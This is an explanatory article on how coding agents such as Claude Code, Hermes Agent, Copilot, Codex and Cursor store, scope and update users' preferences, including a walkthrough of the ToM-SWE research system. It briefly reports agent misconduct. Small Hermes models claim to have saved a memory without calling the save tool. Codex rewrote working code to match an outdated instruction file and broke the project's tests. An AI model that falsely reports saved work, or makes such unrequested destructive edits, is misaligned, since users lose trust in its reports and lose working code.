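# How coding agents model their users' preferences, and the risks of doing so

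## Coding agents and what they keep between sessions

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Some coding agents keep a record of how a user likes to work and use it in later sessions, so the user doesn't have to repeat the same requests.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent fixes it and also tidies three unrelated functions. She tells it to keep its changes small, and for the rest of the afternoon it does. The next week she starts a new session in the same project and asks for a different fix, and the agent rewrites half a file.

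The model is the same one she used the week before, and her instruction did not change it. A model's output depends on its parameters, which are the numbers fixed during training, and on its context, which is the text available to it as it produces its next step. Her instruction entered only the context. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an agent, and each new session starts with an empty context. Cursor's *Rules*, a documentation page for another coding tool, also explains that language models retain nothing between completions. For a preference to last, something has to store it outside the model and put it back into the context later.

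The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. It opens certain files, copies some or all of their text into the context, and leaves the rest on disk. Harnesses differ in where they put the text. Claude Code inserts its standing instructions as a message after the system prompt, the opening text that sets up the model for its job. Hermes Agent, which is made by Nous Research and runs in the terminal and on messaging platforms, puts its memory inside the system prompt. In both cases the model only receives more text to read. Anthropic describes such text as context, "not enforced configuration", and advises anyone who needs to block an action outright to use a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model produces.

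The software also determines when a session ends and a new one begins, so a session can be much shorter or longer than a working day. Every launch of Hermes Agent from the command line starts a new session. On Telegram or Discord, a chat survives restarts and can run for weeks as a single session, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*.

A user model is the set of stored claims about how one person wants the agent to work, such as "prefers small changes." The agent or the person can revise these claims. In most current products, they are scattered among notes about build commands and deadlines. A user simulator, by contrast, is a language model that plays the user in an experiment. Researchers use simulators partly because real records are hard to get. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain of a stark lack of open data on conversations between people and AI coding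 systems.

Wang and colleagues call what the programmer was missing "adaptability", which they define as an agent's ability to update itself from accumulated experience so that its later work improves and it keeps its earlier abilities. The definition covers stored user preferences as well as skills, which are documents of reusable guidance that an agent can consult without changing the model's parameters. They propose measuring adaptability as improvement over successive sessions, but an agent could improve by learning the codebase without learning anything about the user.

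### Four places a preference can live

A preference can be stored in the current conversation, in a file that people write, in notes that the agent writes, or in the model's parameters. The conversation is the simplest of these, since the agent receives the request immediately and in the programmer's own words. A preference stated there lasts at most until the session ends. It may be lost sooner, because many harnesses compact a conversation that grows too big for the context, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic notes that Claude Code re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but an instruction given only in conversation may be lost.

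She could also write the preference into an instruction file, a file of standing directions that people write and the harness loads at the start of a session. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and several agents share the AGENTS.md format. Anthropic recommends adding a line when "you type the same correction or clarification into chat that you typed last session", which is her situation. It also recommends wording concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". By that standard, "keep changes small" is too vague, and "Edit only the functions the task requires" would be better.

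With automatic memory, the agent or its harness writes notes and loads them in later sessions. This saves the user the effort of writing them, but the model chooses what to keep and how to phrase it, and saving can fail. Nous Research reports that the most common complaint about Hermes Agent's memory comes from people who told the agent to remember something and found nothing saved the next day. Usually the model had said it would remember but never called the tool that writes the file. Small models (below roughly 30 billion parameters) often do this.

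Either people or agents can write a skill, so its author determines whether it belongs with the human-written files or the agent's notes. Skills differ from the other files and notes in when they load. Claude Code brings a skill into the context only when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant to the request. OpenAI's *Customization* distinguishes skills, which package repeatable processes, from memories, which carry context forward. A seven-step release procedure suits a skill better than a preference for small changes does, because that preference bears on nearly every task.

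The fourth place is the model's parameters. A developer could in principle train a model further on one person's past sessions until it habitually made small changes. But a provider normally serves the same parameters to many customers, so each person would need a separate copy or add-on, and nobody could correct a wrong entry in it as they would a line in a file. Current coding agents, and most of the systems that researchers have tested, rely mostly on files that people write and notes that the agent writes.

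### How current products store and load preferences

The table gives the main stores in five products, as their makers documented them between May and November 2026.

| Product and store | Who writes the entry | What the entry follows | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | People | A person, a project or an organisation, depending on the file's location | At session start; files in subdirectories when the agent works there |
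| Claude Code, automatic memory | The agent | One project on one machine | Start of the index at session start; detailed notes on demand |
| Hermes Agent, USER.md | The agent | The person, within one Hermes profile | At session start, fixed until the next session |
| GitHub Copilot, user preferences | Copilot | The person, across repositories | When Copilot assembles the context for an agent session |
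| GitHub Copilot, repository facts | Copilot | The project, for every user with the feature | When relevant, after a check against the code |
| OpenAI Codex, Memories | Codex, in the background | The person's Codex installation | In later sessions, if the user has enabled the feature |
| Cursor, rules | People | A person, a project or a team | At the start of the context, when a rule applies |

When people write the files, where they save them largely determines whom the instructions apply to. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels. An organisation can install a CLAUDE.md for everyone on a machine. A person can keep one in her home directory, where it applies to all her projects. A CLAUDE.md inside the project reaches the whole team through version control, the system that records and shares changes to the code. CLAUDE.local.md holds one person's private notes on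 one project. So the programmer's line about small changes applies only to her if she puts it in her home directory, but also to her colleagues if she commits it to the project.

Instructions at different levels can conflict. Codex gathers AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the directory where the user is working, takes at most one per directory, and joins them until they reach a default limit of 32 KiB. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes files nearer the working directory as overriding earlier ones because they come later in the combined text. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation still made a similar claim, giving project rules priority over personal ones because they load later. By November, Anthropic had replaced this with a warning that neither set overrides the other and Claude may follow either. Both harnesses simply join the texts together,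 so the November warning is probably the safer guide for Codex as well.

A programmer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md to record her own habits can stop Claude Code from loading her team's instructions in AGENTS.md in her sessions. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly, but by default it does so only when it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. A setting makes it read both.

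Anthropic added automatic memory to Claude Code in February 2026 and turned it on by default, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*. It is still on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The agent saves four kinds of notes. "User" notes cover the person's role, expertise and working preferences, and "feedback" notes cover corrections and approaches the person has confirmed. "Project" notes record ongoing work, deadlines and decisions, and "reference" notes point to outside information such as an issue tracker. The agent does not save anything it can work out from the code or that is already in the CLAUDE.md files.

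Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists them. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. The notes stay on disk until the model opens them, so the context may contain only a one-line pointer to a stored preference.

By default, Claude Code stores notes by repository, on one machine, even when they describe how a programmer likes to work rather than anything about the project. If she asks Claude Code to remember that she wants small changes, it saves the request in the memory of the project she has open. That note won't be available in her other projects, or in the same project on another machine. To carry the preference across all her projects on a machine, she has to put it in the CLAUDE.md in her home directory.

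Hermes Agent, by contrast, keeps the person's preferences, communication style and habits in a separate file, USER.md, which is tied to a Hermes profile and applies whichever project is open. The file holds at most 1,375 characters, which Nous Research puts at five to ten entries. A second file, MEMORY.md, holds up to 2,200 characters of notes on the machine, the projects and lessons from past work. When a new entry would exceed a limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove old entries to make room. The limits keep the profile short enough to load whole every time, but they also force the model to choose which facts about a person to drop.

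Hermes loads both files only at the start of each session. This lets the model reuse computation it has already done on the opening text. But when a chat on a messaging platform lasts for weeks, a preference saved during it may affect later replies only through what remains in the conversation. The separation between the two files also depends on the model putting each entry in the right one. Nous Research's sample MEMORY.md includes the line "User prefers concise responses, dislikes verbose explanations", which belongs in USER.md according to Nous Research's own description.

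GitHub added personal preferences later. Copilot Memory at first stored only facts about repositories, and *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026) says it was turned on for those individual subscribers in March. GitHub added personal preferences in May. *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026) lists commit style, tone and the structure of pull requests (proposed changes that others review) as examples. These preferences apply in every repository the person uses and don't affect other people's sessions. In August, GitHub (2026) brought memory to agent chat sessions in the JetBrains code editors.

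Copilot has a better way of checking repository facts than of checking preferences. It stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and compares those citations with the current code before using the fact. Because a preference has no code to compare against, Copilot stores it with citations that may include the user's own words and, in GitHub's phrase, "uses its best judgment to confirm the preference still applies". Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, so a programmer back from a long leave might have to ask for small changes again. Copilot's automated code review uses only repository facts, not personal preferences.

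The code editor VS Code makes the same division. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes a user memory that spans all of a person's workspaces and a repository memory for the current workspace. VS Code loads the first 200 lines of the user memory at the start of every session.

Codex is slower to record preferences. Its Memories feature was off by default in May 2026, and at launch OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Once a user enables it, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then extracts preferences, recurring workflows and project conventions in the background and writes them to a folder in the user's Codex directory. It skips short sessions, so it might never record the programmer's complaint about oversized changes if that came in a five-minute exchange. OpenAI's *Memories* tells teams to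 keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in documentation stored with the code.

Cursor tried automatic memory and then removed it. In 2025 it used a second model to extract memories for each project from the user's chats, which it called the "sidecar approach". That November, a user wrote on the company's forum that a long list of memories, one for nearly every mistake the agent had made, had vanished after an update. The reply in that thread, *Are my memories gone?* (2025), was that Cursor had deliberately removed the feature from version 2.1, and that users could export their memories and turn them into rules. The user did so and decided that the rules hardly differed from the memories. Whether personal memory belongs in a coding agent is still disputed, and the products that keep it let users inspect and delete what they store. Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November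 2026, after SpaceX bought it, and kept its harness, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Under the rules that Cursor documented in August 2026, the programmer's wish for small changes would carry over to the next week only if she wrote it down herself.

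## Telling a personal preference from a project rule or a one-off instruction

When the programmer told her agent to keep its changes small, she didn't say how long the request should last or whether it applied to anyone else. People usually leave this out because a human colleague would infer it. An agent that keeps notes must also infer it before it can store the request in the right place.

A one-off instruction is meant only for the current task and should lapse when that task ends. A project rule is a requirement for everyone who works on a codebase or in a team. A personal preference is how one person wants the agent to work for her across tasks, so it belongs in her user model and doesn't apply to anyone else.

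A personal preference can also be narrow in scope, applying only to certain tasks, projects or conditions. Anthropic suggests using the file CLAUDE.local.md for things like a developer's sandbox addresses and preferred test data. These are one person's choices for one project, and they would be useless to her colleagues or in her other projects.

### Four hard cases

A programmer who tells an agent to "use camelCase here" (joining words and capitalising each one after the first) could mean in this function, this file or this repository. If the surrounding code already uses camelCase, she is probably pointing out a project rule that the agent missed. If it separates words with underscores, she is probably asking for an exception, perhaps because this file has to match the names in an outside service. The agent can often tell which by reading the code. Either way, it has learned nothing about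 her own taste, and she may well dislike camelCase.

"Don't add tests for this" sounds like a one-off instruction, and it is one if the user is writing a script that she'll delete tomorrow. But it could also reflect a personal preference for writing her own tests, or a project rule against testing automatically generated files. The worst mistake would be to store "user doesn't want tests". The agent would then leave tests out of code that needs them, and people notice a missing test less readily than a bad one. Knowing the user's reason would resolve most of the ambiguity, so the agent should store it with the request if it can find it out.

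If a user tells an agent to "always explain trade-offs", this looks like a personal preference, because it concerns how the agent talks to her and "always" suggests permanence. She may still want to hear only about significant trade-offs, such as those between two databases, and not about those in a spelling correction. The instruction might also be a project rule, if her team requires every pull request to list the rejected alternatives.

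The subject of a request therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is a personal preference, a project rule or a one-off instruction. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) includes git conventions and the choice of tools among its examples of personal preferences, but many teams fix these for everyone. Teams also set rules for how agents behave. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, found rules about the agent's behaviour in 79.3% of repositories and rules about the code and related files in 88.7%. A language model assigned these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

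The last case is a senior developer whose habit contradicts the team's style guide. The guide requires a short description at the top of every function, but she keeps deleting the ones the agent writes. The agent has good evidence of a real personal preference, but it should still write the descriptions in that repository. To handle such conflicts, the agent needs to know which requirement prevails. Cursor documents an order in which team rules override project rules, and project rules override user rules. Her habit would still govern her private projects under that order. Claude Code has no such order, so the outcome there is less predictable. The whole team may also have stopped following the guide, with her as only the most visible example, in which case the agent would do best to point out the conflict and ask.

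### Stated and inferred preferences

Copilot stores preferences that GitHub describes as "stated or inferred". Users put stated preferences into words, while the agent infers others from their behaviour, such as the edits they make or the suggestions they reject. Inference can capture habits that people would never think to mention.

Inferring a preference also adds a source of error, because the agent has to work out what the behaviour was about, whereas with a stated preference it mainly has to work out the scope. The developer may have deleted a description because she dislikes descriptions or because that one was inaccurate. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test built on real dialogues with general assistants, reports that models have trouble interpreting implicit information about users. This difficulty is a reason to label inferred entries as inferred, so that the agent defers more readily when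 the person contradicts one.

### The case against personal memory

Some developers think coding agents shouldn't keep personal preferences at all. In *Coding Agents Do Not Need Personal Memory*, the pseudonymous blogger softwareguru compares them with other assistants. A customer support bot helps a particular person, so it needs to know that this person has already restarted the router. A coding agent works on something that belongs to a team and outlasts any one developer's involvement. The things worth remembering are therefore the architecture, the conventions and the decisions behind them, and the repository can already hold all of these. The essay gives "Use camelCase here" as an example of a fact about a repository that a personal memory would wrongly store as a personal preference.

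The essay predicts trouble when agents store conventions per person. Two developers' agents can apply conflicting conventions to the same code. A contractor's agent can carry conventions from one client's project into another's. When a developer leaves, her agent's memory may disappear, or it may keep influencing the team without anyone knowing. A bad line in AGENTS.md, by contrast, goes through the same review as code, and the team can see who added it and undo it.

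This argument is strong for conventions, and OpenAI's advice on team rules is consistent with it. But putting a rule in the repository doesn't ensure that an agent reads it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents working without extra prompting opened the project's contribution policy in only 3.5% of 347 runs. The harness loads AGENTS.md automatically but leaves most other documents for the agent to find, so a team has to put its rules in a file that the harness loads.

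The argument works less well for preferences about the collaboration itself. One developer may want a two-line summary after each task, while her colleague in the same repository wants the full reasoning. The length of the agent's replies has no effect on the code, and no single line in a shared file can suit them both. Vaughan (2026) makes this objection in his blog post *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*, arguing that verbosity and review style don't belong in a shared repository file.

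When to consult the user is a harder example. The sample personal file in OpenAI's documentation tells Codex to ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies, which are outside packages that the finished software needs to run. A cautious developer might want this in every project she works on. Her team might reasonably want it too, because everyone has to maintain a package once it is added. So the same instruction can be a personal preference and, in some projects, also a project rule.

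A defender of the essay might reply that a user can write such preferences in a file in her home directory, but that file is still a personal memory, which she maintains by hand. The essay conflates an objection to storing things per person with an objection to letting software write the store. Copilot's repository facts are shared and machine-written, while a CLAUDE.md in a home directory is personal and human-written. The camelCase example counts against personal storage, and the worry about unreviewed notes counts against machine-written storage.

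The essay also predicts that personal memory will decline in coding products. A reply in *Are my memories gone?* reported that Cursor had removed its Memories feature, which would be early support for the prediction. A reply in a later thread on Cursor's forum, *Memory tool dissapeared*, contradicts that report, saying that only the interface for managing memories had been removed. GitHub has meanwhile extended personal preferences from individual subscribers to businesses.

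### What repeated corrections can show

An agent that keeps personal preferences needs a way to decide which corrections to save as preferences. Suppose the programmer tells it to shorten a commit message, the note that describes a saved change. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Let the probability that such a correction reflects a standing wish be 0.3 before the agent has any evidence. If the wish is standing, she makes the correction in a given session with probability 0.6, because some sessions give her no occasion for it. If it isn't, she makes a similar correction with probability 0.15, for some passing reason. After one correction, Bayes' rule gives:

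P(standing | one correction) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63

A second correction, in another session, raises the probability of a standing preference to about 0.87, since each correction multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.15, or 4. A single correction makes a standing preference only somewhat more likely than not, which is weak grounds for a permanent note. The calculation assumes that the corrections are independent. Two complaints about the same commit in one afternoon are not, so the second should raise the odds by less.

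Silence is also evidence. If she sees another long message and doesn't object, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.85, so after one earlier correction the probability drops from 0.63 to about 0.45. But once the agent has stored the preference and started writing short messages, she has no reason to repeat the correction, so her silence is much weaker evidence.

"Standing" still covers both a personal preference and a project rule. The table splits the initial 0.3 equally between them and follows the corrections across two repositories, A and B. The project rule applies only to A.

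| Evidence so far | Personal preference | Project rule in A | One-off instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| One correction in A | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Two corrections in A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Three corrections in A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Two corrections in A, one in B | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

However many times she corrects the agent in repository A, the first two columns stay equal, because a personal preference and a project rule would lead to the same corrections there. The same correction in repository B would be evidence for a personal preference, but weaker evidence if both repositories belong to one company and follow the same rules. If a colleague made the same correction in A, or the team's style guide called for it, that would be evidence for a project rule.

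Where a product keeps its notes affects whether the agent can make this comparison. By default, Claude Code doesn't have its automatic notes about A in context when she corrects it in B. Copilot applies personal preferences across a user's projects, which makes the comparison easier, but it also carries over any project rule misfiled as a preference. The agent could also ask her whether she wants short messages everywhere or only in this project. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the agent would learn more from her answer than from a third correction in A.

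### How a correct entry goes out of date

An entry can be right when the agent writes it and wrong a few months later. A programmer learning a new language wants every step explained, but stops needing that once she knows the language. A team replaces one library with another. A developer who used to want a walkthrough of the code becomes a team lead, spends her days reviewing, and now wants a list of risks instead.

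*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how often people's everyday preferences shift around events in their lives. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants named new experiences they had planned, and rated six related preferences before each one and again about two weeks later. In 17.5% of 470 cases, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The preferences ranged from food to work style, and none concerned coding agents. Some of the changes may only reflect people using the scale inconsistently.

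The researchers used these figures to set the rate at which preferences change in a test of general assistants with 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of about 4,300 conversational turns. At some point a life event changes a preference, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. One user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The model later picks the best of five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

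The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. That figure is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. On average, 29.2% of the models' mistakes on changed preferences matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if the mistakes had been spread evenly. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are small, but all 25 models showed them.

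In a follow-up with two newer models, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations that mattered for 200 questions, which removed most of the searching. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. When human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. So the models often failed to infer the new preference even when they had the evidence. They did worse when they took notes, scoring 21.5% and 42.0%, even though the researchers had told them to record changed preferences. A developer with a new role is therefore better off telling the agent what she now wants than relying on it to work this out from her new job title.

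Older models didn't always follow a changed instruction, even when the user stated the change. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025) simulated a mentor who gives a new colleague coding instructions over as many as 100 sessions and sometimes revises them. For example, the mentor might ask for function names to start with "g_" and later with "h_". Given the whole history, GPT-4o was 67% less accurate than when it received a single instruction alone. This is the closest of these tests to a coding agent's situation, but its models are now old, and they read raw transcripts, whereas current products load short notes.

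The form of the notes can help. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests assistants on everyday tasks, follows one simulated user whose diet changes. A memory that the model kept rewriting as a summary crossed out spicy food and pork when she gave them up. A memory that retrieved the old passages most similar to the current request could not rank outdated ones lower, and it did worse over her 20 tasks. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stores each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and current status. This system beat the other memory systems in the paper's comparison on *VitaBench 2.0* and one other benchmark. *TellOnce* (2026), which covers corrections to coding agents, also emphasizes whether the stored form shows when a preference applies.

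Project rules go out of date as well, which weakens the case for relying on the repository. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files prescribed one convention while the code consistently used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

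Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. When they added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence is a personal preference that applies in all of the user's projects, and here it led the agent to follow the team's code. But each project's instruction file was out of date. If a team has just written down a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence would presumably make the agent follow the old convention.

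Keeping the files current by hand is not easy either. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of one repository that three agent tools edit every day. Outdated statements kept returning as the repository changed, and a single audit by a language model caught only half of them.

### What an agent can check against the code

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains how Copilot checks stored facts about a repository, using the example of a version number that appears in the client code, the server code and the documentation. While reviewing a change that updates all three, Copilot stores the fact that they must match, why this matters, and the file and line where each number appears. When a later session loads this fact, the harness prompts the agent to read those lines first. If the code contradicts the fact or the lines no longer exist,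 the agent should store a corrected version. If the fact is still correct and proves useful, the agent saves it again with a new date.

GitHub tested this by planting false facts with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that agents consistently caught and corrected them, though it gives no counts. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Both results date from before Copilot stored personal preferences, so they are evidence about storing shared, checkable facts about code, not about modeling users.

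Even for repository facts, the check can show that three version numbers match today, but not that the team requires them to match. A rule can also still apply when everyone breaks it. Xu and Wu make a related distinction between a description such as "we use print for progress messages", which an agent can compare with the code, and a rule such as "run the tests before you commit", which it can't.

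A personal preference is even harder to check. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that human intent is not itself code, although software can estimate it and act on it. A developer may make small commits because she likes them, or because her team requires them even though she dislikes them. When Copilot stores a quotation from her as the citation for a preference, the quotation proves that she once said it, but only she can confirm that she still means it.

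Copilot's 28-day expiry rule doesn't solve this problem because, according to GitHub, the timer may reset whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry. The model validates a preference using its own judgement, so an outdated preference that comes up every week could remain stored indefinitely.

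## How an agent builds and consults a user model

In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the model that writes the code also takes notes on the user. ToM-SWE, a research system, uses one agent to write the code and another to study the user's past sessions and advise the first on what the user probably wants. *TOM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and tests it with simulated and real developers. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, added the second agent to OpenHands, All Hands AI's open-source coding agent. "SWE" stands for software engineering and "ToM" for theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people want and believe.

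At each step of a session, the coding agent chooses an action *a* from its context *c*. If π stands for the agent's way of choosing, the paper writes this as:

π(*a* | *c*)

Earlier sessions don't appear in the formula. The second agent, which the paper calls the ToM agent, reads from the earlier sessions as well as the current one and writes a short message *m* about the user. The coding agent then chooses using both:

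π(*a* | *c*, *m*)

The coding agent receives the message but not the history behind it. Zhou and colleagues favour this arrangement because a long history would distract the coding agent from its technical work, and because developers can then optimise each agent for its own job.

### Three levels of memory

The ToM agent keeps its memory outside both models, in three levels. The lowest level stores the full record of every past session. The middle level stores a language model's analysis of each session, covering what the user was trying to do, how she seemed to feel and what preferences her messages suggest. The top level combines these analyses into a single profile of her coding and communication preferences, including how long she wants replies to be and when she is willing to answer questions.

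Each level is shorter than the one below it, which saves context but makes misreading possible. In a sample analysis from the paper, a user planning a database migration writes "Help me migrate the user data", and the model infers that she wants to preserve the data's integrity and prefers to migrate in stages, checking each one. Her message mentions neither preference, and almost any developer would want to preserve the data's integrity.

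The sample profile lists preferences such as "Always add type annotations" and "Write tests first". It doesn't record which projects they apply to, or whether the user stated them or the model inferred them. The ToM agent could search the lower levels for the source, but only if it has some reason to.

Some preferences that the system treats as personal look more like project rules. Three of the 15 developer profiles in the paper's tests include a preference for using "develop" as the main development branch, which a team normally decides for a whole repository.

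When a session ends, the coding agent calls the update_memory tool. The system saves the session record, and the ToM agent analyses it and edits the profile. The ToM agent can add an entry, remove one or change a single field without rewriting the rest, so in principle it can replace an outdated preference. But the simulated developers in the paper's tests have fixed profiles, so the tests don't measure how well it handles changing preferences.

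### From a vague request to a library choice

Zhou and colleagues use the request "implement a web scraper" (a program that collects information from web pages) to explain why an agent needs past sessions. A Python scraper can fetch pages with a library called requests or one called httpx, and the developer hasn't said which she prefers. One of the paper's sample developers prefers httpx because it supports asynchronous code, which can wait for several pages at once. The paper doesn't follow the request all the way through, but it describes the tools in enough detail to work out the steps.

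The coding agent first has to notice that it is missing information. It then calls a tool named consult_tom and sends a question, such as which library this user would want, along with the session so far. If it never makes the call, the user model has no effect and the agent picks the same library it would pick for any user.

The ToM agent starts with the overall profile in its context. If the profile mentions httpx, the agent can answer immediately. Otherwise, it can search the lower levels for words like "scraper" or "HTTP". The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It retrieves the three best-matching sessions, and the agent can open a file to read the full exchange. By default, the agent can search or open files up to three times in total before it has to answer.

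Suppose the user model finds a session from the previous month in which the user replaced `requests` with `httpx`. It returns a suggestion to use `httpx`, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The suggestion enters the coding agent's context, and the agent decides what to do with it. If the project already uses `requests` everywhere, sticking with `requests` may be the better choice. The coding agent can see this because it has the code open.

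After the session, the ToM agent analyses a record in which the developer accepted httpx without comment. Her silence is again only weak evidence. If the ToM agent always counted silence as confirmation, an early mistake in the profile would look increasingly well supported.

OpenHands now offers the ToM agent with the same two functions, using one tool to consult it and another to process past conversations. It keeps the profile in user_model.json, in a folder under the user's home directory. The documentation advises users to check the folder periodically to see what the agent is learning. It also says that requests with more context get better results, even with the ToM agent running.

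### Simulated developers with a past

Existing benchmarks for coding agents didn't include developers' past sessions, so Zhou and colleagues built the Stateful SWE benchmark to test the system. They derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions that OpenHands users had agreed to share. Each profile combines a way of communicating with a set of coding preferences, and comes with 20 past sessions from one developer. GPT-5 rewrote the user's messages in those sessions to fit the profile, for example by shortening them if the profile described a concise developer. The histories are therefore probably more consistent than a real person's.

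The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and similar requests) from Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. A user simulator, also running on GPT-5, rewrote each issue as a casual request and then played the developer while the agent worked. The simulator had the full issue and could answer questions about it, but only in the way its profile described. One sample developer answers questions only before the work starts, usually in fewer than 15 words, and tends to ignore all but the first question in a list. Another welcomes questions at any time and will answer several.

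Zhou and colleagues also used an older benchmark, which they call Ambiguous SWE-bench. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, using GPT-4o to shorten the same 500 issues. GPT-4o kept the specific terminology but cut much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Vague issues in real life usually contain more of these. The simulated user has the full text of the issue but no profile, and the agent receives no past sessions.

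### Where the improvement comes from

With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the agent resolved 59.7% of the Stateful SWE tasks when it could consult the ToM agent and 18.1% when it couldn't. These figures appear in the abstract of *TOM-SWE* and in its listing at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Parts of the paper, including the introduction, give 57.4% and 13.5% instead, but the gap is more than 40 percentage points in both cases.

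The benchmark counts a task as resolved when the code passes the original tests for the issue. Those tests check how the software behaves, not whether the agent chose the developer's favourite library or wrote the kind of commit message she likes, so the benchmark can't show the value of knowing that someone prefers httpx. To pass, the agent mainly needs the technical details that the casual request left out. The past sessions are unlikely to contain those details because they come from other work.

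The profile can still help the agent get answers from the developer. If the developer answers only one question, and only at the start, an agent that knows this can ask its most important question before it starts coding. Without that knowledge, it may start coding, get stuck, and then send four questions after the developer has stopped answering. In eight of the 15 profiles the developer prefers questions up front, and in eight the developer gives short answers, so preferences about communication could account for a large part of the improvement.

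Another possible explanation is that a second model helps simply by reasoning about what the user meant. On Ambiguous SWE-bench, the ToM agent raised the share of resolved issues from 51.9% to 63.4%, although the benchmark supplies no personal history. The 11.5-point gain presumably comes from better reasoning about the current request or from better questions. The Stateful SWE result may include a similar effect. A control that gave the ToM agent another developer's history would help separate this effect from the benefit of knowing the particular user.

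An agent can also recover much of the missing information by asking. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4 to question a simulated user, it achieved 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues. Their figures imply that it resolved about 62% of the vague issues without a user model, close to the 63.4% it reached with the ToM agent. The comparison is rough because their simulated user ran on GPT-4o and could also tell the agent which files to change. Without an explicit instruction to interact, the models they tested went ahead on the vague issue by default, without asking.

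Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which the coding agent searched the old sessions itself, using the same BM25 formula, without a ToM agent to interpret them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this lowered the share of resolved Stateful SWE tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. The simulated developer also rated its satisfaction with each session from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average scores.

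| Model writing the code | No access to history | Searches history itself | Consults the ToM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-480B | 2.48 | 2.54 | 3.24 |

Searching the history barely helped two of the three models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to reason about past sessions, because raw excerpts are of limited use, especially to a model that already struggles with the coding. This is plausible, but Claude Sonnet 4 ran the ToM agent in every case, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 help from another model that they lacked when searching alone. The middle row is a fairer comparison because Claude Sonnet 4 does both the coding and the ToM agent's work. In that row, search alone produced about half of the improvement in satisfaction.

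The consultations cost little compared with the coding. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the ToM agent, the consultations added $0.17 to a session in which the coding agent cost $1.08 on average. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, reduced this to $0.02. With its advice, the coding agent resolved 38.0% of a sample of 100 tasks, still about twice the 18.1% it resolved without advice in the full test. These costs cover the ToM agent's work while the coding agent is solving a problem, but apparently not the processing of old sessions into a profile.

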